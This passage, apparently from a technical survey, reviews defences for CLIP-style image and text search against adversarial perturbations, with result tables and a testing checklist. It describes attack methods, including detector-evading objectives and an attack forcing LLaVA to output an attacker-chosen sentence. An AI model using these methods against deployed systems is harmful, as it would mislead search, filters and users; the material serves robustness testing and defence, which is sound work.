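The defence raises recall under attack from 0.7% to 53.6% and lowers recall on clean images from 71.8% to 66.7%. The paper's summary instead compares the 53.6% with the undefended encoder's clean score of 71.8%, which shows how much recall is still missing under attack.

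The 53.6% figure is probably higher than the true worst case. The attack ran for only five steps and, like the one used in training, pushed matching images apart. On the defended MNIST encoder described earlier, recall fell much further when the attack pulled queries towards a wrong class instead. The defence also helped much less on birds and cars, so a result on one collection is weak evidence about another.

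### Robust versions of CLIP

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, start from a finished encoder and try to keep its clean vectors where they are. Their method, FARE, fine-tunes a copy f of the original image encoder f₀ to minimise

max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖², over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The target f₀(x) doesn't change during training and differs from image to image, so an encoder that gave every image the same vector would have a high loss. FARE needs no labels. Training took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

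An older method, TeCoA, instead trains the encoder to label perturbed ImageNet pictures correctly. The next table compares the two methods on zero-shot labelling, averaged over 13 datasets other than ImageNet. The number after each name is the perturbation budget used in training, in units of 1/255.

| Encoder | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP ViT-L/14 | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
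| TeCoA, 2 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

At the smaller training budget, FARE lost 6 points of clean accuracy on average and gained 43 points under attack at 2/255. The loss of clean accuracy varied widely between datasets. The same encoder lost less than one point on ImageNet, but on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it fell from 62.6% to 25.4%. An operator who searches satellite images therefore can't rely on the ImageNet figure.

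Results on PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes, show a milder form of the collapse problem. The encoder that FARE trained at 4/255 scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% at both attack budgets. The attacks did not lower its accuracy, but a system that gave every image the same label would also get about half of them right.

These results are for labels. For search, FARE's main attraction is that other software can keep using the encoder without retraining. But fine-tuning does move the vectors of clean images, so it is safer to re-embed all the stored images than to search an old index with the new encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if fine-tuning moves an image's vector by s, its cosine with any caption changes by at most 2s divided by the length of the original vector. For a vector of length 10 that moves by 0.5, the limit is 0.1, which could easily be enough to change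 which caption ranks first.

### Search with a robust text encoder

Making the image encoder robust doesn't protect against misspelt queries, so *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to CLIP's text encoder. The attacker may insert, delete or replace up to k characters. The paper's method, LEAF, needs an attack fast enough to use during training. This attack tries a space at 50 random positions in the caption, keeps the position that moves the vector furthest, then tries 50 random characters there.

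The image search test used 1,000 text queries on MS COCO. A slower and more thorough attack edited each query to bring its vector closer to that of an unrelated sentence, without creating any new English words. The table gives recall@1, averaged over three of these unrelated sentences. The robust versions use robust encoders for both images and text, but the attack changed only the text.

| Encoder | Version | Clean | One edit | Two edits |
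|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Original | 49.1% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Robust | 48.7% | 45.1% | 40.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Original | 58.6% | 47.8% | 39.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Robust | 56.8% | 53.0% | 49.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | Original | 60.6% | 47.9% | 37.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | Robust | 56.0% | 52.3% | 48.7% |

The defence barely reduces ViT-L/14's recall on clean queries. It lowers ViT-g/14's recall by 4.7 points on clean queries and raises it by 4.4 points on queries with one hostile edit. By average recall alone, the robust ViT-g/14 would be worth using only if more than half of all queries contained such an edit, or more than about 30% if the attacker made two edits per query. But average recall is the wrong standard for a content filter, because one missed item may matter more than many slightly worse searches.

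The attacked scores are averages over the three target sentences. Recall would be lower if the attacker picked the most effective sentence for each query. Aiming directly at a rival image might lower it further, since a query doesn't have to resemble an unrelated sentence to return the wrong image.

Each robust encoder protected only against attacks on its own type of input, text or images. ViT-L/14's accuracy on ImageNet images attacked at 2/255 was still 0.0% with a robust text encoder and the original image encoder, but rose to 46.0% when both encoders were robust. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and did not test an attacker who alters text and image together.

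### A guarantee from averaging

A stronger attack could lower any of the attacked scores above. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, give up some accuracy and a great deal of speed to get a guarantee that holds against every attack within a certain L2 size. They replace the encoder f with a smoothed encoder g, which adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting vectors:

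g(x) = average of f(x + z), where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Moving x slightly changes g(x) only slightly, even if f changes abruptly, because noisy copies of the original and shifted images have nearly the same distribution.

The guarantee concerns the class of the nearest neighbour. Let D be the distance from g(x) to the closest stored item of a wrong class, minus the distance to the closest item of the right class. If the query's vector moves by less than D/2, the nearest neighbour must still have the right class. For embeddings of length one, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

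r = 2σ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + D/8)

can move it that far. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 1 and D = 0.4, r is about 0.25.

The guarantee allows the nearest item to change, as long as its replacement has the right class. The same argument would guarantee that a particular item stays nearest if D were the gap between the two closest stored items. That gap is never larger than the current D and is often much smaller, so the radius would shrink too. The guarantee also covers only changes to the query.

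Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a radius of 0.25 changes each value by only about a sixth of one 8-bit step. D cannot exceed 2, so r is at most about 1.35σ. The largest σ that Wu and colleagues tested was 1, on pixel values from 0 to 1, and noise that strong hides most of the picture. An L-infinity budget of 1/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 1.52, which is above the limit of 1.35 at σ = 1, so at these noise levels the formula cannot guarantee protection against every change of one step per pixel value.

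Part of the weakness comes from using D/2, which ignores direction. If item c in the earlier example belongs to a wrong class and has no rivals, D/2 is only 0.034, although the query has to move 0.375 before c overtakes a.

The average can't be computed exactly, so a tester has to estimate it by sampling and subtract an allowance for sampling error from D. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, 128-dimensional embeddings and 99% confidence, the formula gives an allowance of 0.068. That allowance still left about 4% of the correctly answered queries without any guarantee. With 10,000 copies, the share was 14%.

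Evaluating one image with 100,000 copies took about three minutes on the GPU that Wu and colleagues used. The stored images also need smoothed vectors, so a collection of a million would take one such GPU nearly six years. Stronger noise allows larger radii but lowers recall, although training the encoder on noisy images recovers some of the loss. The method suits a small, valuable collection better than general image search.

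### Filters and detectors in front of the encoder

Compressing or blurring an upload takes much less computation than retraining the encoder, but the face-pair attacks it weakened were not designed to withstand it. Zhou and colleagues note that many defences that transform, reconstruct or randomise the input are still vulnerable to an attacker who adapts to them.

If T is the processing step, the test has to attack f(T(x + δ)), the function the system computes, with the budget still limiting δ, the change to the upload. The tester can use the substitute gradients described earlier for rounding, and the averaging for random steps. If a defence's benefit disappears under this attack, the defence was only hiding the gradient from an attacker who didn't know about it.

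A detector needs a different objective, because the attacker now has to change the search result and also avoid an alarm. Suppose a detector gives each upload a suspicion score S and rejects it above a threshold t. The attack can minimise

margin + λ [S(x + δ) − t]₊

The second term is zero whenever the upload would pass the detector, so it affects the attack only when the upload would fail. The tester should try several values of λ and count only perturbed queries that both pass the detector and change the result.

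An attack's success rate can be much higher when the attack also targets the detector. Suppose an ordinary attack changes 700 of 1,000 results and the detector catches 650 of them, leaving a success rate of 5%. An attack that also targets the detector might change only 500 results but get 400 of them past it, for a success rate of 40%. The second rate is the one to report, along with the share of clean uploads that the detector rejects. At a million uploads a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 10,000 rejected pictures. Detectors for hubs need the same tests.

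### Testing before and after

A fair comparison between the old system and the defended one keeps everything fixed except the defence.

1. **Use the same queries and the same index rules.** The tester re-embeds the collection with the new encoder but keeps every other setting.
2. **Measure clean recall on both systems.** Report it by type of image as well as overall, since a small average loss can hide a failure like the one on satellite pictures.
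3. **Compute new perturbations for each system.** The attack on the defended system must include any filter, detector or averaging step.
4. **Test several budgets.** They should include values below and above the training budget, and at least one norm that training did not use.
5. **Attack harder than the training did.** That means more steps, several random starts, more than one objective and a search that doesn't use gradients.
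6. **Combine the attacks query by query.** Report robust accuracy next to the neighbour-change rate and the noise control.

Skipping the third step can make almost any defence look successful. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA, which describes pictures using CLIP's image encoder, at 4/255. The altered pictures reduced its caption score (CIDEr, multiplied by 100) to 3.1. With an encoder trained using FARE at 2/255, LLaVA scored 115.5 on the same pictures, as if they had not been altered. But when they attacked this new version directly at the same budget, its score fell to 31.0.

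The number of attack iterations matters too. In a separate test, the goal was to make LLaVA output an exact sentence chosen by the attacker. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded every time after 10,000 iterations but much less often after 500, so a shorter test would have made even the undefended system look fairly safe.

Panum and colleagues found a similar problem in VisualPhishNet, which recognises phishing sites by comparing screenshots. Its developers had tried to make it robust, but under a stronger attack its recall@1 was 42.8%, lower than their results had suggested. A contrastive encoder with no defence scored 35.7% under the same attack and beat VisualPhishNet by 14 points on clean screenshots.
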